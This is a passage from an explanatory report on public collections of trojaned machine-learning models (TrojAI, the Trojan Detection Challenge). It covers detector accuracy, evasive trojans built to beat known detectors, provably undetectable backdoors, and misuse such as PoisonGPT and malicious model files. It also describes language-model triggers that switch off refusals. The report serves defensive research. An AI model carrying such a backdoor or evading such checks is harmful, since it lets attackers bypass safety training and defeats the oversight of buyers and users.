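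TrojAI's data contain hints of both effects. In the question-answering round of September 2021, detectors were right about 78% of the models with at least 3,108 poisoned training examples and 88% of those with fewer. By contrast, in a network-traffic round they were right about 62% of the lightly poisoned models and 94% of the others, although the 62% comes from only 21 answers. Hughes and colleagues built their collection of trojaned language models partly to fill this gap. They varied the share of poisoned training examples from 1% to 10%, but most of their models are at the upper end.

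### Clean models with triggers of their own

A clean model can learn a shortcut that works like a trigger, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan. Their example is an image classifier whose training pictures of cows always have grass in the background. The classifier may learn that grass means "cow" and then label a sheep in a meadow as a cow. Anyone who discovers this rule can exploit it, even though nobody planted it.

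Trigger inversion is especially likely to raise a false alarm in this case, because a patch of grass may be the kind of change it is designed to find. TrojAI's test team studied the problem by looking for likely weak spots in models without planted trojans, then probing them with patches. The team also looked for natural trojans in large language models.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the user wants to know. It counts as an error on the leaderboard because the model has no planted trojan. A buyer who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model might find the warning useful, and Reese and colleagues suggest that trojan detectors can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. But the alarm would badly mislead a buyer who is trying to find out whether a supplier is malicious.

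There are ways to tell the two kinds of weakness apart. Reese and colleagues describe a detector by Huster and Ekwedike that uses the fact that a change designed to fool a model on one image is more likely to work on other images if the model has a trojan. This is a difference of degree, so it is less helpful when a clean model has an unusually strong shortcut.

The Applied Physics Laboratory's group thinks that adversarial training, TrojAI's remedy for such false alarms, may also have made the planted trojans harder to detect. When it searched for possible causes of good and bad detection in two rounds, adversarial training came up in both. The group also cites experiments on an earlier attack, WaNet, in which adding noise during training made reconstructed triggers larger and so less suspicious. The effect in TrojAI was probably small, because adversarial training hardly mattered in the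 decision-tree analysis of several rounds.

The distinction is even harder to draw in language models, as Hughes and colleagues found when they tested random tokens. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained to drop its refusals after a trigger, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, 22 other candidates worked better than the planted trigger. In three other safety classifiers, the trigger stood out clearly, and the matching clean models had no comparable token. That comparison is convincing, but it requires a matching clean model. Without one, Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to deploy a model, but being easy to jailbreak doesn't establish that anyone tampered with it.

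### When the attacker knows the detectors

In most TrojAI rounds, the trojans stayed the same while the teams improved their detectors. But real attackers can study published detectors and adapt their trojans. One track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested such adaptation by asking entrants to make trojans that three known detectors would miss.

Each entrant submitted 200 trojaned digit classifiers. The organisers mixed them with clean ones, ran the three detectors and took the highest AUC as the entry's score, so lower was better. The organisers' own evasive trojans scored 0.74. The three best entries scored 0.54, 0.53 and 0.49, so by this measure none of the detectors did much better than guessing on them.

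Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing the AUC of two of the detectors below 0.5. A defender can reverse the ranking of a detector with an AUC of 0.2 and get an AUC of 0.8, so some of the trojans were easier to detect than their scores suggested. Even after allowing for this, the winning entries were harder to detect than the organisers' trojans. They also reduced Xu and colleagues' query-based detector to chance, although the organisers had trained it on those entries' trojans.

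The attack for the final round came from NJUST, one of the three best teams.

| Detector | AUC in the final round (%) |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 100.00 |
| IUB | 100.00 |
| Exness | 99.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3 |
| Xu and colleagues' detector | 49.8 |
| ABS | 49.0 |

Trojans that had defeated the established detectors were thus fully detectable by new ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors doesn't guarantee evading all possible ones. This is good news for defenders, but the attack was fixed before the defenders made their final entries. NJUST might have beaten the new detectors if it had been able to respond to them. IUB's detector was also a classifier that learned directly from network weights, so it needed examples, which an attacker with a new method wouldn't provide. The networks were also all small digit classifiers.

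Evading detection can make a trojan less effective or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained language models to behave as much like the original model as possible on ordinary inputs, which should make a trojan less conspicuous. Trojans that switch off refusals then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models trained without the constraint. Training also roughly halved the general performance of the 8-billion-weight models. But in the smaller models, trojans that make answers strongly negative still worked about 68% of the time. Khilar's attacks on trigger recovery from weights had even less of a downside, since the triggers kept working.

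### A proof that some trojans can't be found

The contest can't show whether defenders will always catch up. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some trojans can't be detected by any efficient method, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. A method is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

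Their first construction works with any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. An investigator who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the trojan. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The construction doesn't protect the attacker from an investigator who can open the model and notice the extra component, and TrojAI allowed detectors to examine the model this way.

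The second construction is more troubling because it withstands inspection by someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which fills the first layer with random numbers, keeps them fixed and trains only what comes after. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Telling the tampered numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard because of its links to problems about geometric lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

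The proof and the contest results are compatible. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, every layer of the networks was trained, and the trojans didn't use cryptography. A perfect score on these networks shows that one kind of attack leaves detectable traces. The proof shows that, if its assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every possible attack, but it doesn't cover the trained networks in the public collections. It also doesn't rule out defences other than inspecting the finished model. For example, a buyer who chose the random numbers used in training and could repeat the training exactly would notice if the supplier had used different ones.

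### One trojan in a thousand models

In the earlier example, with 20 trojaned models among 1,000, the detector raised more false alarms than correct ones. Nobody knows what proportion of the models people download are trojaned, but it could be much lower. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the results would be as follows:

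| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, have a trojan. In a collection where half the models have trojans, about 95% of the models the same detector flags would have one.

The detector is still useful. A model that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a trojan, down from 1 in 1,000. A buyer with plenty of alternatives could reject every flagged model and lose only 5% of the clean ones. The false alarms matter more to someone who needs a particular model or wants to accuse a supplier.

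A second check on the flagged models would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 trojaned models and 250 of the 4,995 clean ones, so roughly one in four of the models flagged twice would be trojaned. Reese and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for future defences, starting with methods that need little computation and following them with more accurate ones that need more. In practice, though, both checks might well flag a clean model with a natural trojan.

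The error rates in this example are close to those of a real detector. In the experiment on settings, the Purdue team's detector, which had an AUC of 0.992, made the same number of errors for every value of two of its settings. The counts imply that it missed three of 60 trojaned models and flagged five of 59 clean ones, for a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

If 1 model in 1,000 had a trojan, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be genuine. A developer could lower the rate by raising the detector's cut-off, but the detector would then miss more trojans. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take more than 3,000 clean models, even if the detector raised no false alarms on them. The sentiment round of April 2021, one of TrojAI's largest tests, had 480 test models in total.

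## What research did open release make possible?

Open release let researchers test detectors on trojaned models that someone else had built, and some detectors did much worse on these than on models the testers had built themselves. The number of people who used the collections is harder to establish, partly because several of the best-known studies came from teams that IARPA was already funding.

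Selective Amnesia and BAIT, for example, each have a lead author in the final report's list of contractor teams. IARPA also funded the linear weight classifier by Huster and colleagues. These researchers would have had TrojAI's training models even if NIST had published nothing, so their results are better evidence for the value of the programme than for the value of openness.

### Counting the users

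The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge has the clearest figures. Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions, or about 17 each.

Some of the entrants were already working on TrojAI. The final report lists Di Tang and Zihao Wang, two authors of the competition paper, among the Indiana University researchers, and an entry under Di Tang's name tied for first place in the final round. The contest also attracted newcomers. Exness, which won the detection track, shares its name with an online broker that had no TrojAI contract, and one of the paper's authors gives an address at the broker.

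TrojAI's leaderboard is less informative because it identifies teams only by name. TrojAI's announcement of the first round's holdout results, for example, doesn't show which of the four teams had funding.

Downloads are a poor measure too. NIST keeps the TrojAI models in Google Drive folders, which have no public download counts. Zenodo does count downloads of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge's files, but the organizers spread them over at least eight overlapping records and replaced the detection track's validation set during the contest, so one entrant could account for several downloads.

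Studies that ran detectors on the released networks are better evidence of use than citation counts, which would include people who never opened a model.

### A detector's home advantage

In 2025, researchers in Switzerland, Iran and Japan used TrojAI's image classifiers to test a new detector called TRODO. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, start with pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as heavily distorted photographs. A classifier with five classes should be unsure about such a picture and give each class a probability of about 0.2. TRODO then alters the picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the classifier's confidence in its answer. It averages the increase over many pictures:

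score = average of (confidence after − confidence before).

The researchers choose the size of the alteration so that a clean comparison model reaches an average confidence of 0.5. With five classes, this gives the clean model a score of about 0.3. If a suspect model reaches 0.85 after alterations of the same size, it has a suspiciously high score of 0.65. The idea is that a trojaned model has learned to respond strongly to a pattern unrelated to the object in the picture, so meaningless alterations raise its confidence more easily.

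TRODO's developers first compared it with existing detectors on networks they had trained themselves, then on TrojAI's. The table shows the percentage of models that four of the detectors labelled correctly. About half the models in each set have trojans, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Models tested | MM-BD | UMD | K-Arm | TRODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own, ordinary training | 79.3 | 75.4 | 65.0 | 90.7 |
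| Researchers' own, adversarial training | 62.1 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 87.3 |
| TrojAI, June 2020 | 73.2 | 79.2 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| TrojAI, August 2020 | 55.8 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| TrojAI, December 2020 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 77.2 |
| TrojAI, February 2021 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | 51.3 | no result | no result | 61.3 |

MM-BD was the best of the older detectors on the researchers' ordinary models, but it was close to guessing on four of the five TrojAI rounds. K-Arm was mediocre on the researchers' models but the best of the older detectors on the first four TrojAI rounds. It came from a TrojAI team, which had every reason to tune it to models like those in the rounds. A shared collection can therefore expose a detector that works only on its testers' models, but it can also overstate how well a detector works if the detector was developed alongside the collection.

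TRODO looks less impressive on the TrojAI models. Mirzaei and colleagues say it beats earlier methods by a large margin, which is true on their own networks. On TrojAI's, K-Arm was more accurate in two of the four rounds where both have results, and TRODO led by at most 2.1 percentage points in the other two. TRODO's main advantage there was speed, at about 107 seconds per model in the August 2020 round compared with 29 minutes for K-Arm. Its accuracy on the September 2022 models was 61.3%, which would have been hard to predict from the 90.7% it achieved on Mirzaei and colleagues' own networks.

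Mirzaei and colleagues also found that adversarial training made trojans harder for most existing detectors to find, which supports TrojAI's decision to add such training in its December 2020 round. UMD's accuracy fell by 14 points between the August and December rounds, which fits this finding. MM-BD was already near chance in August, so adversarial training can't explain all its failures.

### Making sure that the detector was working

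When a detector fails in an experiment, it may have a real weakness, or the researchers may have set it up wrongly. A public collection with known labels helps researchers determine which is the case.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) used TrojAI this way in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, the study of training intensity described in the previous section. Before testing detectors on their own trojans, they ran the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round.

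| Detector | Clean models correctly passed (%) | Trojaned models caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
| Classifier based on weight statistics | 100 | 69 |

All three detectors worked reasonably well. The researchers then trained new models on film reviews and hate-speech data, and PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review trojans, even those planted with ordinary settings. The same software had caught 81% of TrojAI's trojans, so a broken installation is unlikely to be the cause. Gentler and more aggressive training each made detection harder still in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

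The third detector in the table is Yan and colleagues' adaptation of the winning entry from the 2022 challenge. The original entry had an AUC of 99.98% in the contest. On TrojAI's text models, the adapted version missed nearly a third of the trojans. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they use different measures and different models, but a contest can't provide this kind of follow-up by itself. Outside researchers have to test the winning method elsewhere.

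The study covers only one language model design, RoBERTa-base, and only trojans that cause misclassification, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would work on today's chatbots.

### When the programme borrowed models

TrojAI's staff also benefited from other people's releases. Reese and colleagues say the programme had little opportunity to study trojans planted through human feedback. The organisers of the 2024 "Find the Trojan" contest had published five models with such trojans, and TrojAI's test team used one to study how a trigger works inside a language model.

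The team asked the model to help rob a bank. It refused, but agreed when the team added the trigger to the end of the request. The team then measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier word as it processes text. The trigger received a large share, which suggests that the harmful answer depended on it. This evidence is modest because the analysis used a single request. The trigger is also seven tokens long, and adding up the attention to all seven makes it look more important compared with a one-token word.

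Members of the test team also entered the 2024 contest on making triggers recognisable to people. Their program, FEUD, searches for a patch that makes the classifier give the target answer. A second model describes the patch in words, and an image generator uses the description to turn the patch into a more natural picture. The organisers then showed the pictures to 100 people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options.

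| Trigger | People who recognised it from FEUD's pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 92 |
| Fork | 85 |
| Green star patch | 45 |
| Jaguar texture | 13 |
| Elephant-skin texture | 5 |

People recognized the elephant skin trigger less often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so FEUD's pictures of it were misleading. FEUD still had the second-highest average recognition rate in the contest. TrojAI's leaderboard scored only whether a detector could identify trojaned models, so the test team needed another group's benchmark to measure whether people could understand a reconstructed trigger.

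### What if the models had stayed private?

Research on trojan detection would have continued without open release, because small trojaned models take little compute to train. Mirzaei and colleagues' main benchmark has 320 networks for each of ten combinations of dataset and attack pattern, or 3,200 in all. *MLDS* (2021) describes a separate collection made for studying weights. For each of five simple tasks, its creators trained classifiers on 800 clean and 800 trojaned networks. Without special tuning, the classifiers scored between 78% and 99% on one of the tasks. In 2019, Xu and colleagues built more than 4,000 networks for their detector.

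If TrojAI had been private, the field would have lost few basic ideas about small image classifiers, but more of its ability to compare detectors. *Odyssey* (2020) introduced its own collection and also tested its detector on models from NIST and another university group. Without public collections, it could have reported only how well the detector worked on its own trojans.

Several recent methods look for trojans by comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base. Researchers developed these methods without a shared collection of trojaned models. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, each team had tested its method on its own models with its own measure of success, so it was hard to tell which method worked best. Karra and colleagues had made much the same complaint about image classifiers in 2020. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a common set of trojaned models, ran all the methods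 on it and put five of the models on Hugging Face.

They trained these models themselves, but took the idea for their control models from TrojAI. The control models are trained on data that contains the trigger but don't learn any hidden behaviour. Published methods for building a collection can therefore be useful to people who never download it.

Shared models also make it easier to see when separate groups have found the same thing. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, concluded from the 2023 challenge that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than making the models misbehave. Straznickas and colleagues had already found this with their winning entries. Both groups worked on the same models and planted triggers, so different test sets can't explain the difficulty.

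Without TrojAI, there might have been no collection at all for some kinds of model. Few image researchers would know how to put a trigger into a PDF file without breaking it, or have a reason to train hundreds of classifiers of hijacked network traffic. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) also found few published defences for game-playing agents. It describes one that succeeded on both LavaWorld rounds, but that method resembles the detector from SRI, a TrojAI contractor, so the success may be due to the funded programme.

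The LavaWorld models would have needed little storage and probably little compute to train, since all 714 from the first round take up only 228 MB. Most of the effort went into designing the task, planting the trojans and checking that they worked. Large language models, by contrast, also take a lot of compute to train.

Sealed testing guarded against tuning to the answers because NIST kept some models private, so that benefit did not come from openness. Outsiders did gain access to the test while NIST was running it. NIST also published the testing software, so another institution could set up a similar service with new models.

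### Fewer outsiders than IARPA had hoped

In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), programme manager Kristopher Reese invited outside researchers to test their detectors and credited the programme's partners with an "outsized impact" on the scientific literature. Two years later, Reese and colleagues wrote that the datasets had given researchers around the world opportunities to develop new methods, but that they had engaged the research community less than they had hoped.

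Both statements in the final report seem fair. The studies above show that outsiders used the models, and some of that use would never have appeared on the leaderboard. But the studies don't show that the whole collection became a common standard. Yan and colleagues used text classifiers from January 2022, and Mirzaei and colleagues used image classifiers from September 2022 or earlier. *DeBUGCN* (2025), another detection study, used 752 image classifiers from the June 2020 round. None of these three studies tested detectors on TrojAI's malware classifiers, game-playing agents or large language models.

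TrojAI's entry process may have put some researchers off. Its sealed test required much more work from someone who only wanted to try out an idea than the Trojan Detection Challenge did. Entrants in that challenge ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded predictions, up to five times a day in the validation phase. The challenge also offered prize money, and it attracted its 70 active teams in less than four months.

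The organisers of the 2022 challenge published the test networks but kept their labels secret. This protected the test set for future contests, but it also prevented later users from scoring new detectors on it independently. Huster and colleagues instead held back a tenth of the training networks for testing in each trial, or 25 of the 250 for each task. They averaged the results over repeated trials, but they couldn't compare their scores directly with those on the contest's leaderboard.

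Storage is a barrier for only some rounds. The official TrojAI models and the leftover models total about 4.5 TB, which would take more than four days to download at 100 megabits per second. But all 180 models for studying code survival take up only 45 MB, and the 2022 challenge's 8,000 networks take up just over 60 GB.

Running a detector can be harder than storing the models. Mirzaei and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, running on one RTX 3090 graphics card, needed more than 23,000 seconds for each model in the August 2020 round, and they reported no accuracy for it. At that speed, scanning all 1,392 models in the round would take more than a year.

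The models are also getting old. *DeBUGCN*'s 752 classifiers use ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, designs from 2015 and 2016. They are still useful for checking whether a new detector can find a simple trojan, but success on them is weak evidence that it would work on current systems. TrojAI's largest language models have about 9 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues write that the programme's gaps include speech models, reasoning models and AI agents. Anti-BAD shared more trojaned language models in 2026, but no clean ones.

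### What rejected models are good for

The 28,235 leftover models come from ten of TrojAI's 27 rounds.

| Round | Official models | Leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 2,664 | 15,464 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 360 | 5,469 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 1,008 | 2,106 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,583 | 1,835 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 1,119 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,584 | 867 |
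| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 144 | 396 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 360 | 390 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 814 | 349 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 240 | 240 |

They are valuable partly because the official models had to pass a filter. In the question-answering round, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and at giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the expected one. The test team's study of weak triggers, described in the previous section, depended on models that had failed this filter.

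Outside researchers can now do similar work on question answering, but they can't repeat the more worrying tests on large language models. The April 2024 round accepted a large language model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the publicly released models don't include the 12 weaker ones that the test team used.

The surplus models that met the criteria can also be used as extra training data. Weight analysis needs many labelled examples of the same kind of model, and the Android malware round supplied only 120 for training. Even if most of its 5,469 surplus models were unsuitable, the rest could still make the training set several times larger. Researchers would have to check that the surplus models don't differ from the official ones in ways a detector could exploit.

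The failures could also show which trojans are hard to plant. A collection of only successful attacks makes planting a trojan look easier than it is. To estimate how often attempts fail, researchers would need to separate the models that did not meet the criteria from those that were merely surplus, and find out how many others the test team did not keep.

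## Has anyone misused the released models?

No one is known to have used a model from these collections to cause harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody appears to track the models after download and most kinds of misuse would leave little trace.

The search for misuse covered all 68 case studies in the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It also covered the threat chapter of TrojAI's final report and security researchers' reports of malicious models. It included only one query of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI, and no systematic search of the news, so it could have missed a case reported only in the news.

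### What the records contain

None of MITRE's 68 case studies mentions TrojAI or the Trojan Detection Challenge. MITRE labels 50 of them as exercises, in which researchers demonstrated an attack, and 18 as incidents. None of the incidents involves a trigger hidden in a model's weights.

In two of the incidents, people corrupted what a model learned. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse in 2016. In the other, someone flooded the malware-sharing service VirusTotal with mutated copies of a ransomware program, and several security vendors began to classify them as ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run. Both are data poisoning in the general sense rather than backdoor attacks, since neither depended on a secret trigger.

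Searching for misuse is harder because security companies usually use "backdoor" and "trojan" for software that gives an intruder access to a computer. One of the 18 incidents has "backdoor" in its title, but it involved ordinary malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service.

Three of the exercises more closely resemble the trojans in the public collections. One is PoisonGPT, described below. In another, researchers took apps from Google Play and added a small trigger-detecting network to the models inside them. They found 54 apps vulnerable to this attack. In the third, researchers hid instructions in the template that formats a user's text before a language model receives it. The attack worked on 18 models without changing any weights, so it would not have been detectable by analyzing the weights.

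The catalogue is an incomplete record of attacks. MITRE added five case studies on 31 July 2026, so later releases may well include relevant ones. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at a MITRE centre, describes new case studies from a project with industry, which suggests that the catalogue's contents depend partly on what companies choose to share.

The threat chapter of TrojAI's final report describes most publicly known cases of model poisoning as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. The real incidents it covers include attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter and a ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage of model training. None of them involves a released TrojAI model. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a news article about the final report, also mentions no misuse and describes the report as focused on the hypothetical.

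TrojAI's researchers also ran the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is useful evidence because they were looking specifically for trojans. But a single trojan in a little-used model would not count as a coordinated attack, and the detectors might have missed it anyway, since their AUCs were below 0.6 in TrojAI's last language-model detection round.

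One later report may be a counterexample to the claim that nobody has seen trojans in the wild. The AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in China that puts false data and backdoors into large AI models. It names no model or trigger and has no apparent link to the public collections. Until someone traces the original reporting to find out whether "backdoors" here means hidden behaviour in weights, it would be too strong to say that no such attack has ever happened.

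### Attacks on model-sharing sites

Attackers upload malicious models to public sites, but the recorded attacks hide code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the network. Many models are stored in a Python format called pickle, which can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file. This is simpler than a backdoor because the attacker doesn't need to train anything or wait for a trigger.

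Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in model files from model poisoning. Malware scanners can look for suspicious code in a file, but a poisoned model contains no such code because it learned the harmful behaviour through training.

Five reports describe malicious files on Hugging Face. Researchers at the security firm JFrog found the most, according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. MITRE's catalogue includes a case that another security firm, ReversingLabs, discovered. The security firm Rapid7 describes attackers who used model files to take control of computers. The two most recent reports are *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) and Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026).

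| Report | What the files did when loaded | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, in Kowatek | Performed hidden actions on the user's device | About 100 uploads, most of them apparently harmless demonstrations |
| ReversingLabs, in MITRE ATLAS | Gave the attacker remote control of the computer | Several models |
| Rapid7 | Installed remote-control malware | Not stated |
| *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* | Connected to the attacker's server to receive commands | One model, downloaded 108 times in three days |
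| Ali | Collected information and sensitive files, and contacted outside servers | One repository with two malicious files |

All five reports concern malicious code in files rather than behaviour hidden in weights. The fake Qwen2 model had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB file with the attacker's code.

This count partly reflects what the investigators could find. They can recognise code that connects to a stranger's server as malicious, but a trojaned model's weights look like any other model's. Even if both kinds of attack were equally common, reports of malicious code would still outnumber reports of trojaned models.

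Some security companies suggest that trojans in weights are already causing incidents. In the summary of *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel define backdoored models as ones with malicious behaviour embedded as statistical triggers, then write that real-world incidents on Hugging Face and GitHub have highlighted the risk. They don't name any incidents in the summary, and the known ones on Hugging Face are much better described as malicious code than as trojans in weights.

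### PoisonGPT

The best-known example of a model with altered weights on a public site was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In 2023, the company modified GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first landed on the moon. The altered model worked normally on most other questions.

Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which is "EleutherAI" without the "h". Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page had a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, with no mention that the model would give false information. People downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules.

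Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered and wanted to study it, and that it was unlikely to have been used in a real product. He had an interest in playing down the harm, but no victim has come forward. The company was also advertising a product that certifies which data a model was trained on.

The PoisonGPT demonstration showed that a stranger could upload an altered model under a deceptive name and that ordinary testing might not reveal the change. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces MITRE's account of the case, the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. The demonstration is weaker evidence about whether anyone would be fooled into using such a model. The altered model was also easier to expose than a typical trojan, because anyone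 who asked the right question would get the false answer.

### Could someone deploy a released model against a victim?

Most of the released models would be of little use to an attacker because nobody has a reason to deploy them. A carmaker won't install a classifier of invented traffic signs, and a security company is unlikely to adopt a research model trained on Android malware from 2010 to 2012.

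The language models could more plausibly be misused. Someone could upload one of TrojAI's altered Llama models to a sharing site under a new name, as Mithril did with its own model. But the released trojans do things like advertise invented products, which would be of little use to an attacker. The five models from the 2024 "Find the Trojan" contest are more dangerous, because their triggers make them answer harmful requests. If a company unknowingly used one in a chatbot, anyone who knew the trigger could bypass the model's safety training.

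An attacker would usually do better to make a new trojan than to reuse a released one. Defenders also know the published triggers, and the target behaviour might not suit the attacker's purpose. Planting a new trojan can also require few resources, as the model-editing attack BadEdit showed. The collections therefore probably add little to the danger of trojan attacks.

### Could someone mistake a trojaned model for a clean one?

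No report of such a mistake has turned up, but it would be easy to make. In TrojAI's first round, the label that shows whether a model is trojaned is in a separate file, so someone who copies only the weights to another site would leave out the warning. NIST's catalogue has also described some test partitions as training data, so even the official labels can confuse people.

An attacker could cause the same mistake deliberately. MITRE ATLAS includes an exercise by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team showed that an attacker could register the name of a Hugging Face account that its owner had deleted and upload a different model at the old address. Software that still used the address would fetch the replacement. Unit 42's replacement models contained malicious code, but models with trojans in their weights would have reached users in the same way.

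People install AI components without checking them. In another exercise in the catalogue, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher could count them because the add-on contacted a server. The 108 downloads of the fake Qwen2 model are harder to interpret, since some may have come from automated scanners or curious researchers.

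An honest mistake would usually do little harm, because an ordinary user is unlikely to type "mercury laboratory thermometer" and set off the trojan by accident. But some TrojAI triggers are common idioms, and a developer who adapts a trojaned model to a new task may pass the trojan on to people who never visited NIST's site.

### Could attackers learn from the collections?

*BadNets* explained the basic method of trojaning a network in 2017, before the first collection was released, and the software TrojAI used in its early image rounds has been openly available since 2020. The collections and their documentation add more specialised knowledge, such as how to put a trigger into a PDF file without breaking it, or how to keep a trojaned network's weights close to those of a clean one.

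Attackers learn from public work on other kinds of attack. The fake Qwen2 file used an old PyTorch storage format that researchers had already documented as a way past scanners. Whoever flooded VirusTotal with mutated ransomware used metame, a publicly available tool. Criminals probably read about trojaned models too.

But attackers also tend to choose the easiest method that works. In one of the 18 incidents, the makers of phishing websites altered company logos by hand. This fooled the image classifier that compared brands, although other parts of the system still caught the sites. A trojan takes more effort and patience because the attacker has to train or edit a model, persuade someone to adopt it and then get the trigger into an input. An attacker who puts malicious code in a file only has to persuade someone to adopt it.

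This would explain why trojans in weights are missing from the incident reports, but the situation could change. If sites stopped accepting files that can run code, for example, attackers would have more reason to hide behaviour in the weights.

### Could attackers tune trojans against published detectors?

They could, as Khilar and entrants in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge have already shown. No record shows a criminal doing the same.

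Criminals do seem to have tuned malicious code in this way. The files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face appeared to be deliberately corrupted. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that the site used, had to read a whole file to judge it. The attackers' code came before the damaged part, so it ran even though the scanner couldn't finish reading the file. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner.

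A public detector helps even an attacker who doesn't understand how it works. If the detector catches 95% of trojaned models and its misses are independent, an attacker who trains 50 trojaned models and runs the detector on each has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The attacker can then release only that model. A detection rate measured on randomly chosen trojans therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who can run the detector before releasing a model.

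The public collections make this easier by providing labelled models, which an attacker can use to train detectors like those a buyer might have. A buyer can keep the detector or its settings private, or combine several detectors that work in different ways. So far, attackers have had little reason to go to this trouble, because there is little sign that buyers routinely check models for trojans.

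### The organisers' defence of evasive trojans

Unlike most collections, the 2022 challenge paid people to make trojans that were harder to detect. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about "gain-of-function research", a term from biology for experiments that make an organism more dangerous in order to study it. They give several reasons for thinking the benefits far outweigh the risks.

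One reason to worry less about misuse is that the track used only toy models. Deploying the entries would do little harm, since a trojaned classifier of handwritten digits threatens almost nobody. However, the methods used to make them may work on larger models. The organisers defend leaving language models out of the contest by pointing out that detection methods for images have carried over to text. If so, some evasion methods may carry over too.

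Later work suggests that this happens only partly. When Hughes and colleagues made trojans in language models less conspicuous, some kinds mostly stopped working and others kept working.

Mazeika and colleagues also point to a healthy tradition in which researchers publish new attacks and others then defeat them. In their own contest, for example, new detectors caught the evasive trojans in the final round, although the defenders knew that the attack existed and the attackers couldn't respond. A published defence also protects nobody until someone installs it. The history of Picklescan shows the danger of this delay. Hugging Face improved its scanning only after attackers had got malicious models onto the site, and in 2026 the fake Qwen2 model got past its scanners again.

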